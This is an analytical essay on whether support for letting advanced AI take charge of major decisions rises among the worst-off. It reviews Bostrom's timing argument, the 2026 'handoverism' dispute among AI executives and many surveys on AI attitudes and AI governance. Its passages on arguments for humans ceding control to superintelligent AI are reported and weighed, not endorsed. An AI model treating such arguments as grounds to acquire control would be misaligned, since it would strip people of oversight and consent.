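# Do moral judgements about AI's future track living standards, and should the worst-off decide?

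## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

People disagree about whether humanity should ever let advanced AI take charge of its major decisions. One explanation is that people whose lives are worse now have less to lose, so the poor, the sick and the insecure are more willing than the comfortable to gamble on an AI-run future. Some people conclude that those with the worst lives should count for more in the decision, or should make it.

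Suppose two people are offered a gamble in which an advanced AI takes charge of the world. If it goes well, everyone gets a long, healthy life without want, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. The first person is a farm labourer of 58 with failing kidneys, who lives a day's travel from the nearest dialysis machine. The second is a healthy accountant of 35 with a house, savings and a pension. The labourer might accept a one-in-three chance of disaster, while the accountant might refuse a one-in-twenty chance. They have different *acceptable-risk thresholds*, meaning the highest chance of catastrophe at which a gamble is still better than the present course for a given person or group.

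The labourer and the accountant differ in their *living standards*, meaning their material conditions, health and security. Income is only one measure of these. The *worst-off* are the people with the lowest wellbeing on some stated measure, so who counts as worst-off depends on the measure chosen. A millionaire with a month to live is among the worst-off by health but not by income.

### The argument in five steps

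Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People's acceptance of futures in which AI takes charge falls as their living standards rise.
2. This is because badly off people have less to lose if things go wrong and more to gain if things go right.
3. So the caution of comfortable people reflects their position.
4. The worst-off have the strongest moral claim on what happens.
5. So the worst-off should count for more in the decision, or should make it.

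The claim that acceptance falls as living standards rise (1) is factual, and surveys can test it. The explanation offered for it (2) is also factual, but it combines two claims. The first is that the labourer stands to lose less and gain more. The second is that this difference in stakes shapes people's opinions. The labourer could still refuse a gamble that is in their interest, for religious reasons or because they don't believe the promise.

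Disbelief would be reasonable. A commenter under *the costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the corporations that own AI would care for the poor and sick, when many people already cannot afford existing cures. If that pattern continued, the labourer would bear the full risk of disaster and receive little of the benefit. The claim about interests would then be false for the people it describes.

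The argument starts to move from fact to judgement with the caution of the comfortable (3). Whether comfort causes caution is a factual question, but no survey can settle whether caution with that cause deserves less respect.

The last two steps are moral. One way to support the strong claim of the worst-off (4) is *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. A prioritarian can hold this view whatever the polls show, so disproving the factual steps would not refute the moral ones. What the moral steps would then recommend about AI depends on what the worst-off want and on what would be good for them.

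### Where the parts come from

Nobody seems to have published all five steps of the argument together, and people have mostly made the claims separately. The nearest thing to a full statement is a few pages in the philosopher Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when it would be best to launch AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom likens the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In a section on distribution, he observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier date than people who are satisfied and secure. He adds that giving priority to the worse-off would probably make the best launch date earlier.

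Bostrom's analysis supplies the claim about interests, the priority for the worst-off and the milder half of the conclusion, but not the claim about opinion. He warns in a footnote that what people say they want may not match their interests, since they may hold different beliefs about the danger, care about other people or misjudge what is good for them. He also does not propose that the worst-off decide. His subject is the launch date, and he says that the analysis does not on its own imply particular policies.

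Bostrom works from a *person-affecting view*, on which a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. Suppose a disaster in 2040 kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, the loss is the billions of lives cut short, while on an *impersonal* view it also includes all the generations who would otherwise have been born. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can care about every living stranger equally, so the view is not a form of selfishness. Bostrom adopts it as one of several perspectives and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

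If only the living count, the loss from a catastrophe is the value of their remaining lives, which is smaller when many of those lives are bad. If possible future generations count as well, they could make up nearly all of the loss, and poverty today would hardly reduce it. The labourer might still want the gamble for himself, but his poverty would be a much weaker reason to think the gamble was right.

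### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute began over whether people should cede decisions to superintelligent AI at all. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called his industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share a sense that this is inevitable but do not agree that it is good. He urged his audience to reject this consensus. In November he published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

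In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. The employee did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. Teslo discusses this vision as "handoverism", in which humanity survives and entrusts the direction of its future to AI. She objects that it is hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity plays in this.

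The disagreement reached a wider public on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society will want to turn decisions over to AI in life-critical cases, and that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Mills quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, against the idea of a handover. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

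Amodei answered the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, so the two executives' stated positions agree.

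Some critics did not believe Amodei's disavowal. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought that most AI companies know handover is a poor solution but have nothing better, and that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

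The case for handover that Mills describes rests on competence. Its supporters say that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical, just as it would make sense for people to drive far less once driverless cars prove safer. This argument doesn't depend on how well anyone lives now. The argument from living standards reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, and the most visible supporters of handover don't fit it well. Teslo and Williams both find them in and around the AI companies of the San Francisco area, which is not a poor community. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, contrasts them with a poll in which most Americans took a negative view of an AI-run future. A small group of enthusiasts cannot refute a claim about how opinion varies across whole populations, but their views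 do suggest that people who live comfortably need not be cautious about AI.

### Using AI, hurrying it, delegating to it and handing over control

Much of the quarrel turned on what counts as giving up control. In his reply, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports, Amodei separated handing over governance, which he opposes, from automating a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks clearly desirable in many cases. For the argument from living standards, four attitudes need separating:

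- **Using AI.** A nurse asks a chatbot to explain a drug interaction, then decides what to do.
- **Wanting AI developed fast.** A man with motor neurone disease hopes the laboratories hurry, because he wants a cure. He may also want people to stay firmly in charge.
- **Letting AI make particular decisions.** A city allows an AI to run its traffic lights, and the council can switch it off.
- **Handing over control.** An AI has final authority over a country's budget, courts and army, and people may be unable to take that authority back.

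Someone can hold any of the first three attitudes and still reject a handover. Enthusiasm for chatbots in a poor country is therefore weak evidence that people there would let an AI govern them. According to Bostrom, the interests of the badly off favour an early launch, but someone can want an early launch without wanting to be ruled by AI. Expecting AI to take charge, as Ball's colleagues and Teslo's acquaintance do, is also different from approving of it, and a careless survey question could record such resignation as approval.

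The line between delegating decisions and handing over control is sometimes unclear. In a 2024 essay, Amodei sketched, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That would delegate only one function of government, but one of the most important. People could also lose control without choosing to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that finance and politics will become too complicated for any human to understand. A proposal that Teslo attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander would be a handover by any definition. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, roughly meaning that it shared their values, they might ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

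### Wanting something for oneself and thinking it right

A *self-interested preference* is what someone wants for their own sake, while a *moral judgement* is what they think is right for everyone, whatever they personally stand to gain. The labourer may consistently say that he would take that chance and that nobody has the right to take it on behalf of his neighbour's children. Only the second statement is a moral judgement about an AI-run future.

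The difference between being willing to take a gamble and thinking it permissible matters little for most gambles, because people can take them alone. Bostrom's surgical patient risks only her own life, so her consent goes a long way towards making the operation permissible. But nobody can accept the AI's offer alone, because if the labourer takes the gamble, the accountant has to take it too. Even perfect evidence that poorer people would gamble for themselves therefore wouldn't show whether they think the gamble is permissible, which is what bears on whether moral judgements track living standards.

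Concern for particular people lies somewhere between self-interest and moral conviction, because it extends beyond oneself but not to everyone. Bostrom gives the example of an old person with a beloved grandchild, who may prefer a slower timetable than she would if she considered only herself. Answers to survey questions about whether people are "excited" or "worried" about AI can reflect self-interest, family feeling and moral conviction at once.

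### Counting interests, counting votes and deciding alone

The conclusion that the worst-off should "count for more, or decide" covers three arrangements. They are easiest to see in a smaller case, such as a government considering a dam that would bring electricity to a region and flood part of it.

If the government *weights interests*, its officials add up the gains and losses, counting those of poor households double. The officials still decide, and they need not consult poor households. If the government *weights votes*, it holds a referendum in which each poor household casts two ballots and every other household casts one. Poor households then express their own views, but they can still be outvoted. If the government gives them *sole authority*, only poor households vote, and the result binds everyone, including families whose homes will be flooded. Any of these schemes could also apply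 to whole districts or countries instead of individual households, in which case a rich family in a poor country would count for more than a poor family in a rich one.

Bostrom's paper goes only as far as giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off. Accepting that does not commit anyone to giving the worst-off extra votes, which needs a reason to depart from equal votes, or to letting only them vote, which needs a reason to deny most people a vote on whether they live or die. The arrangements can also give opposite answers. Suppose an AI-run future would on balance be good for the poorest tenth of humanity, but most of them oppose it. Extra weight on their interests would favour the handover, while a ballot restricted to them would stop it.

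## What surveys show about living standards and attitudes to AI

The argument from living standards starts from the factual claim that the better people live, the less willing they are to accept a future in which AI takes charge. Pollsters have mostly asked milder questions, such as whether AI makes people excited or nervous, or whether it is good or bad for humanity. Surveys on AI making political decisions are rarer and need separate treatment. The milder questions still test the claim indirectly, because it would be surprising if poorer people were keener to be ruled by AI but no warmer towards it in general.

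The claim can mean that people in poor countries approve of AI more than people in rich countries do, or that poor people approve of it more than richer people in the same country. The argument is that a person's own circumstances shape their opinion, so it depends on the second meaning. Surveys give some support to the first meaning but very little to the second, and several results suggest that richer people within a country approve more.

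### Comparing countries

Each year the polling company Ipsos asks people in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. Many people say yes to both. In the 2025 round, an average of 52% were excited and 53% were nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. The sample was 23,216 adults, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics about AI. In the 2026 round, which covered 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. It suggested that the divide is between publics that want to protect the status quo and those that want to change it.

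That sounds like the argument from living standards, but people can want change without living badly. A prosperous person can find their society intolerable, and a poor one can fear losing the little they have. Ipsos made a different suggestion about the 2025 results, that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks", meaning what people expect rather than what they have now. The two suggestions have different implications for someone who dislikes the present and expects worse to come. On the first, they should welcome AI because they have no status quo to protect, but on the second, their pessimism should make them wary.

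The AI company Anthropic found a similar regional pattern among its own customers. It invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Software rated each person's overall sentiment towards AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* classes 67% of interviewees as positive, meaning a rating of 5 or above. Negative sentiment was 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 36% in Western Europe and 33% globally. Because the global positive and negative figures add up to 100%, "negative" seems to include people with a neutral rating.

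Income fits this pattern only roughly. South Asia is poorer than Latin America, yet its rate of negative sentiment was higher, at 31%. All the interviewees had also already chosen to use Claude, and people in a poor country who have a suitable device, a connection and a reason to talk to a chatbot are an unusual group. Not all of them are comfortable. One Nigerian entrepreneur described living hand to mouth with no savings, and hoped that using AI better might help. But the farm labourer with failing kidneys is unlikely to have been among the interviewees. Anthropic notes that its users are probably early adopters, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears.

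Online polls, including Ipsos's, have a milder version of the same problem, as two recent surveys illustrate. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) reports on 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the Indian sample 77% had a university degree, compared with between 43% and 48% in the other three. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports on an online panel survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had a low level of education, and 48% had a high income by Indian standards, whereas 13% of the American respondents had a high income by American standards. The pollsters weighted the responses to correct for education, but this meant counting some Indian respondents about 17 times. Comparing India with America in such data therefore partly means comparing well-educated, well-off Indians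 with ordinary Americans.

The best check on these polls is a survey that sends interviewers to people's homes. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports such a survey for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey covered 25 countries in the first half of 2025, with face-to-face interviews in all nine middle-income countries. Pew asked people whether they were more excited than concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

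In these figures the gap between richer and poorer countries almost disappears. On a simple average of the country results, 16% of people were mainly excited in both the 16 high-income countries and the nine middle-income countries. The share who were mainly concerned was 36% in the high-income countries and 32% in the middle-income ones. Most of that difference arises because more people gave no answer in the middle-income countries, about 12% of the sample compared with 3% in the high-income ones. Among people who answered, 37% were mainly concerned in the high-income countries and 35% in the middle-income ones.

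Individual countries also fit the claim badly. In Brazil 48% were mainly concerned about AI, almost as many as in the United States (50%). The least worried publics were in South Korea (16%), a rich country, and India (19%), a poorer one. Israel had the largest share who were mainly excited (29%). Greece doesn't fit Ipsos's idea about the status quo well. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI well, the lowest share in the survey, which does not suggest they were content with how things are run. Yet 47% were mainly concerned about AI and 10% mainly excited. Trust in regulators is only one sign of contentment, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

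Poushter and colleagues report a strong correlation between GDP per head and the share of adults who have heard or read a lot about AI (0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the United States (GDP per head of about $86,000), 47% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya (about $2,200). The correlation concerns awareness of AI rather than approval, and the report gives no correlation between GDP per head and excitement or concern.

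Low awareness also makes the answers from poorer countries harder to interpret. Only 48% of Kenyans said they had heard even a little about AI, but 91% said how its spread made them feel. So more than two-fifths of the Kenyan sample described feelings about something they had not reported hearing of. In India the figures were 46% and 74%. The people least likely to have heard of AI probably include many of the worst-off, whose opinions matter most to the argument.

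The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, deals with this by letting respondents say that they have never heard of AI. Its latest round asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is closer to a moral judgement than Ipsos's question about respondents' own feelings. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, interviewed from 2024 onwards. Of these, 19,389 thought AI was good for humanity and 14,414 thought it was bad. Another 4,730 had never heard of it, and most of the rest didn't know.

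Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by people's values and social position, without using national income or opinions about AI. The groups still differ a good deal in wealth, since most of the rich countries fall into the third.

| Group | Countries | Had a view, as opposed to never having heard of AI | Favourable, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5% | 65.7% |
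| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 87.0% | 57.3% |
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 94.2% | 61.0% |

The third group, of mostly rich countries, ranks second in approval, ahead of a group that includes Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, so approval does not simply fall as countries grow richer. The ranking also depends on whether people who have never heard of AI are counted. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough share of favourable answers with those people included. That share is 54% in the first group, 50% in the second and 57% in the third, which puts the mostly rich countries first. The second ranking is no more accurate than the first, because never having heard of AI is not disapproval. But a ranking that changes with this choice is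 weak evidence about whether approval tracks living standards.

### Comparing people within a country

Comparisons within countries are even stronger evidence against the claim. In about half of the 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues cover, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. The argument predicts the opposite, because education and living standards usually go together within a country, though they are not the same. This result needs some caution because less educated people in several of these countries were also less likely to answer.

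Flanders and Nungsari used a broader measure, "structural advantage", which combines twelve survey items on a person's education, economic position, occupation and place of residence. They compared each respondent with the average for their own country, so a well-placed Kenyan counts as advantaged even if a poor Swede has more money. They then tested whether advantaged people were more likely to think AI is good for humanity than less advantaged people with similar values.

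To define "similar values", they had first divided respondents into eleven profiles, again without using opinions on AI. In four of the eleven, more advantaged people were reliably more favourable to AI. These four profiles varied widely: secular cosmopolitan liberals, religious social traditionalists, secular moderates, and a group hostile to immigrants and other outsiders. The same association appeared in the secular group of countries taken together. In the other profiles it was too weak or uncertain to be considered reliable, and they describe no reliable association in which more advantaged people were less favourable.

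This doesn't establish that becoming better off makes people like AI. Flanders and Nungsari call their study exploratory, and the details of their results change somewhat when they define the profiles differently. Income is only one component of structural advantage. Their model also controls for trust in institutions, use of news and belief in science. Education or money may affect opinion through some of these, in which case the adjusted figures would understate the total difference between advantaged and disadvantaged people. But the claim under test implies a negative association, and they found a positive one or none.

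Belief in science was the best predictor of approval of AI. Respondents who said science and technology make the world better were usually more favourable to AI than those who said they make it worse. Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict people's view of AI from their other answers. Given one person who thought AI good and another who thought it bad, the model identified the favourable one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, this fell to about 75%. The drop is small because other answers carry some of the same information. When Flanders and Nungsari fitted a separate model for each country, the science question was among the leading predictors far more often than any other question. Where the association was reliable, a typical step up in optimism about science went with a rise of between 5 and 17 percentage points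 in approval of AI, depending on the profile.

Differences between the eleven profiles accounted for only 0.70% of the variation in people's answers, so nearly all the disagreement about AI is between people with similar values. Approval ranged from 49.1% among the religious social traditionalists to 62.2% among a group of secular individualists, but most profiles' averages were within a few points of the overall average. Statisticians measure the variation in yes-or-no answers as the share of yes multiplied by the share of no. About 57% of those with a view were favourable, so the variation is 0.57 × 0.43, or roughly 0.245. Squaring the differences between the profiles' averages and the overall average, then averaging the results, gives about 0.0017, which is 0.7% of 0.245.

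This figure makes it unlikely that any broad social type has a settled view of AI, though it concerns value profiles and so doesn't measure how much income matters. Disadvantaged people also differ in their views. Among people in a profile marked by few resources and little participation in public life, 53.1% were favourable, which is below average. In the largest profile, whose members also have few resources but are religious and support redistribution, 60.3% were favourable.

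Two other surveys report results by income, but neither measures approval of AI directly. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Within countries, agreement rose with income, age and education. Wanting regulation is different from disliking AI, just as a person can think aviation wonderful and still want strict rules for aircraft. So although richer people look more cautious here, the result doesn't clearly support the argument. In the same analysis, people who knew more about AI were also more in favour of regulating it.

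In another part of their survey, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which of each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international, so the effect of each feature could be measured separately. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That preference was weaker among what Lundgren and Tallberg call elites, meaning people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, even though people with higher incomes agreed more strongly that AI needs rules. Neither result fits a simple account in which comfort makes people afraid of AI. Both deserve some caution, because neither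 analysis was planned in advance.

Lundgren and Tallberg's country-level results fit the claim better. Support for regulation was lowest in India and South Africa, and the preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. But China, an upper-middle-income country, had the highest support for regulation, and its preference for safety was too weak to distinguish reliably from none. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on technology-driven growth because their economies are at an earlier stage and have large AI industries. That would be a preference about national development, which rich Indians could share too.

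The survey by Jacobs, which Google DeepMind supported, also asked people how much guaranteed income, as a share of salary, they would need before they would give up their job. After Jacobs adjusted for occupation, age and country, workers in the top third of incomes asked for about one percentage point less than those in the bottom third, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is some evidence about attachment to work, but not about whether richer people approve of AI.

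None of the main results compares sick people with healthy ones, so these surveys don't show whether people with incurable diseases are more eager for AI than their healthy neighbours.

### How the two comparisons can disagree

It may seem odd that approval could be higher in poorer countries but also higher among richer people. There is nothing contradictory about it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each of two countries is half poorer and half richer people, and that they approve of AI in these proportions:

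| | Poorer half | Richer half | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Rich country | 35% | 45% | 40% |

Average approval is 25 points higher in the poor country (last column), but within each country it is 10 points higher among the richer half. Concluding from the country averages that poverty makes people favourable to AI would be an example of the *ecological fallacy*, which is inferring differences between individuals from differences between group averages. The inference fails here because something about the poor country, perhaps a young population, fast growth or a trusted government, raises approval among all its people, whatever their income.

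Now suppose that even the richer half of the poor country has less money than the poorer half of the rich one. From the poorest group to the richest, approval is 60%, 70%, 35% and 45%. Approval rises with income within each country but is lower in the rich country than in the poor one. The world's poor would still approve more on average than the world's rich, but an individual's poverty would not be the reason.

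Real surveys contain reversals of this kind. Flanders and Nungsari found that in most of their profiles, people who believe in science are more favourable to AI, but the group of countries with the lowest average belief in science had the highest approval. Poushter and colleagues found a similar pattern for awareness of AI. In many countries, people who have heard more about AI are more often excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, against 19% of those who had heard a little. Richer countries have many more people who have heard a lot about AI, yet their populations are on average no more excited than those of poorer countries.

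A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that living standards include things a whole country shares, such as safe streets, clean water and working hospitals. A well-paid person in a poor country may still drink unsafe water or die for lack of an ambulance. The drop in favourability between countries could then be an effect of living standards, and private income would be the wrong measure of them. The surveys don't rule this out. But the defender would still have to explain why people with more money and education, who can usually pay to avoid some of these problems, are not less favourable to AI than their neighbours. The claim is also hard to test, because countries differ in many other ways. Following the same people for years as their circumstances improve or worsen would be a better test than any single round of interviews.

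### Other explanations for the differences between countries

Where people in poorer countries do seem keener on AI, one plausible reason is that they worry less about jobs. Among the people Anthropic interviewed, worry about jobs and the economy predicted overall sentiment better than any other concern. About 25% of North Americans and 22% of Western Europeans raised it, against 18% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic suggests that losing work to AI feels abstract where AI has not yet entered most workplaces, especially to people with more pressing economic troubles. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Rich countries have more office jobs, so more of their people have reason to worry.

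This explanation is close to the idea that comfortable people have more to lose, but it makes different predictions. If exposure to job loss matters, a badly paid call-centre worker whose job is highly exposed should be more worried than a retired landlord, who has no job for AI to take. If comfort matters, the landlord should be more worried, having more to lose in a catastrophe. Within countries, though, exposure explains less than one might expect. It should make educated office workers the most worried group, but in many countries they are not. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulating AI was about the same across occupations.

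Trust in institutions fits some of the national differences better than wealth does. In India, where few people were mainly concerned about AI, 89% trusted their country to regulate it. In Brazil, Italy and Greece, which differ in wealth, about half were mainly concerned and between 22% and 37% trusted their country to regulate AI. The pattern also holds among individuals in 19 of the 25 countries surveyed by Poushter and colleagues, where people who are excited about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it. There are exceptions, such as Australia, where 65% trusted their country but 49% were mainly concerned. It is also unclear whether trust makes people calmer about AI or whether people who like AI see less need to doubt those in charge of it. Flanders and Nungsari found that confidence in institutions went with approval of AI in several profiles, but once their model accounted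 for other factors, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with disapproval.

Age alone could produce a gap of a few points between poorer and richer countries, because poorer countries have younger populations and young people like AI more. Suppose that in every country 20% of adults under 35 and 40% of older adults are mainly concerned about AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's samples, 47% of Indians and 24% of Germans were under 35. Then 31% of Indians and 35% of Germans would be concerned. This difference is as large as the raw gap between middle-income and high-income countries in the face-to-face and telephone interviews.

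Differences by age also count against the idea that people's stakes decide their opinions. Older people have fewer years to lose in a disaster and are more likely to need cures that do not yet exist, so Bostrom reasons that, other things equal, it is in their interest for superintelligence to arrive sooner. Yet in most of the countries surveyed by Poushter and colleagues, the over-50s were more worried than the under-35s (59% against 18% in Greece). The question was about AI in daily life, which older people may find unfamiliar or unhelpful, so it did not measure their views on superintelligence. But their answers do suggest that familiarity can affect opinions more than what people stand to gain.

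People in rich countries have heard the most about AI, but they are not the most enthusiastic about it. If familiarity raises enthusiasm between countries as it does within them, something else must be offsetting it. Perhaps people in rich countries hear different things. Someone who reads daily about layoffs and lawsuits and someone who has seen a neighbour use a chatbot to start a business might both report having heard a lot. The surveys measure how much people have heard about AI, but not what they have heard.

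Culture is the vaguest of the explanations, and the evidence doesn't support a simple version of it. Of the eleven profiles that Flanders and Nungsari describe, two are both religious and restrictive about family and sexual morality. One of these is the least favourable to AI of all the profiles, at 49.1%, while the other is among the more favourable, at 60.3%. Secular groups are just as divided. National circumstances of some kind do seem to matter, though, even between about equally comfortable countries. Jacobs found that British and American workers thought AI worse for society than for themselves. Danish workers, who are no poorer, thought it better for society than for themselves. The Indian workers in the sample, who were mostly urban and educated, held the same view as the Danes more strongly. Many of them feared for their own jobs but were still relatively hopeful about what AI would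 do for their country.

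## Whether approval of AI extends to handing it control

Most people who like AI don't want it to govern them. Support falls steeply, often among the same respondents, when pollsters ask who should decide rather than whether AI products are useful. The argument from living standards is about handing control to AI, so answers about excitement or benefit are a poor guide to whether people would support that.

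### How far answers move with the question

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, runs a series of online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, in 2026, 1,103 people in 69 countries took part. Their support for giving AI a part in public decisions depended heavily on the part:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives | 36.6% |
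| Comfortable with an AI representing their arguments | 26.6% |
| Common ground identified by AI should be the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| Would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf | 3.7% |

The top and bottom rows are consistent because many people think AI would be a better delegate than a politician, but few want to delegate their decisions. The top row compares AI with politicians. The question behind the bottom row also let people keep the decision for themselves, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them. In total, about 12% wanted a human or an AI to decide for them, and roughly three in ten of those preferred an AI, which is not far below the 36.6% who rated AI above their representatives.

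People can realistically take part in community decisions, but nobody can sit in on every decision about a national budget. The 3.7% may therefore understate support for AI in matters where the only alternative is a politician. The project also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% that it should never set a criminal sentence. Most participants therefore rejected greater accuracy as a reason to hand decisions to AI, at least for laws and punishments. The remaining third did not rule out AI lawmaking, but they did not necessarily want it.

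The project recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and does not present these figures as a representative poll. The participants were mostly urban and comfortable with technology, and 67% were under 35. Young people tend to be warmer towards AI, so the sample may exaggerate approval. It also leaves out people without reliable internet access, who include many of the worst-off.

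Responses to the "better decisions" statement were almost the same in earlier rounds. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37% for one round in 2025, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38%. Many more people, 58%, trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which pools the 2025 rounds. People may trust a chatbot more without thinking it would run a town better. The project's *Democracy and AI* attaches the 58% to the "better decisions" statement instead, but this is probably a mix-up, since the project's other accounts all give between 36% and 38%.

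*Democracy and AI* also contains the 2025 finding closest to support for a handover. In it, 28% of participants agreed that AI should overrule existing rules or officials when it works out that the outcome would be better, while 3.7% wanted an AI to decide community matters. Part of the gap may come from the format, since people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, whereas the 3.7% had to choose AI over other options. The statement also assumes a better outcome and could make people think of a single emergency instead of permanent rule.

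American answers follow the same pattern. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of American adults trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. While 47% thought AI was better than professionals at translating languages, 12% thought it was better at writing legislation and 10% at judging court cases. Only 17% and 13% expected it to be better at those two jobs in ten years. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 22.3% of Americans said that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. Many Americans who reject AI government may therefore do so because they expect it to be incompetent. Most Global Dialogues participants still refused when they had to set that worry aside.

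### An experiment on the loss of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what happens when people think about the costs of delegation. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read about tax administration, welfare claims and the assessment of defendants for bail. For each subject, the researchers picked one of five descriptions at random:

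- Human officials do the work, as they do now.
- AI does routine parts of the work and brings tangible benefits.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the government comes to depend on it and loses the human capacity to do the work.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may not be able to challenge its decisions fully.
- AI brings the same benefits, but it is hard to see how it reaches its decisions or what happens to private data.

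After each description, participants rated their trust in government and how strongly they felt that control over its important decisions was slipping away. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same amount.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the average sense of lost control from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Participants could trust their government more for using AI and still feel that they had less say. Adding any one of the three drawbacks to the description lowered trust below its level for human officials and raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4.

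Opinions on using more AI changed just as sharply. Among people who had read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI. Only 23% of those who read about AI's benefits did, perhaps because they were already satisfied with the AI described. Among those who also read about a drawback, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

The description of dependency matters most here, because people may be unable to reverse a handover. But the tasks were routine administrative ones, far short of final authority over a country. The participants also read nothing about the faults of human officials, who can be just as hard to understand or challenge. A description of a corrupt tax office might have moved opinion the other way. The averages cover everyone, so they don't show whether poorer people mind losing control less than others do.

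In an earlier German experiment by Starke and Lünich, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people similarly considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. They consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone.

### Polls on superintelligence and an AI-run world

Polls on superintelligence come mainly from the United States, and majorities there oppose it. In a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought that humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). In an Associated Press–NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important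 for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

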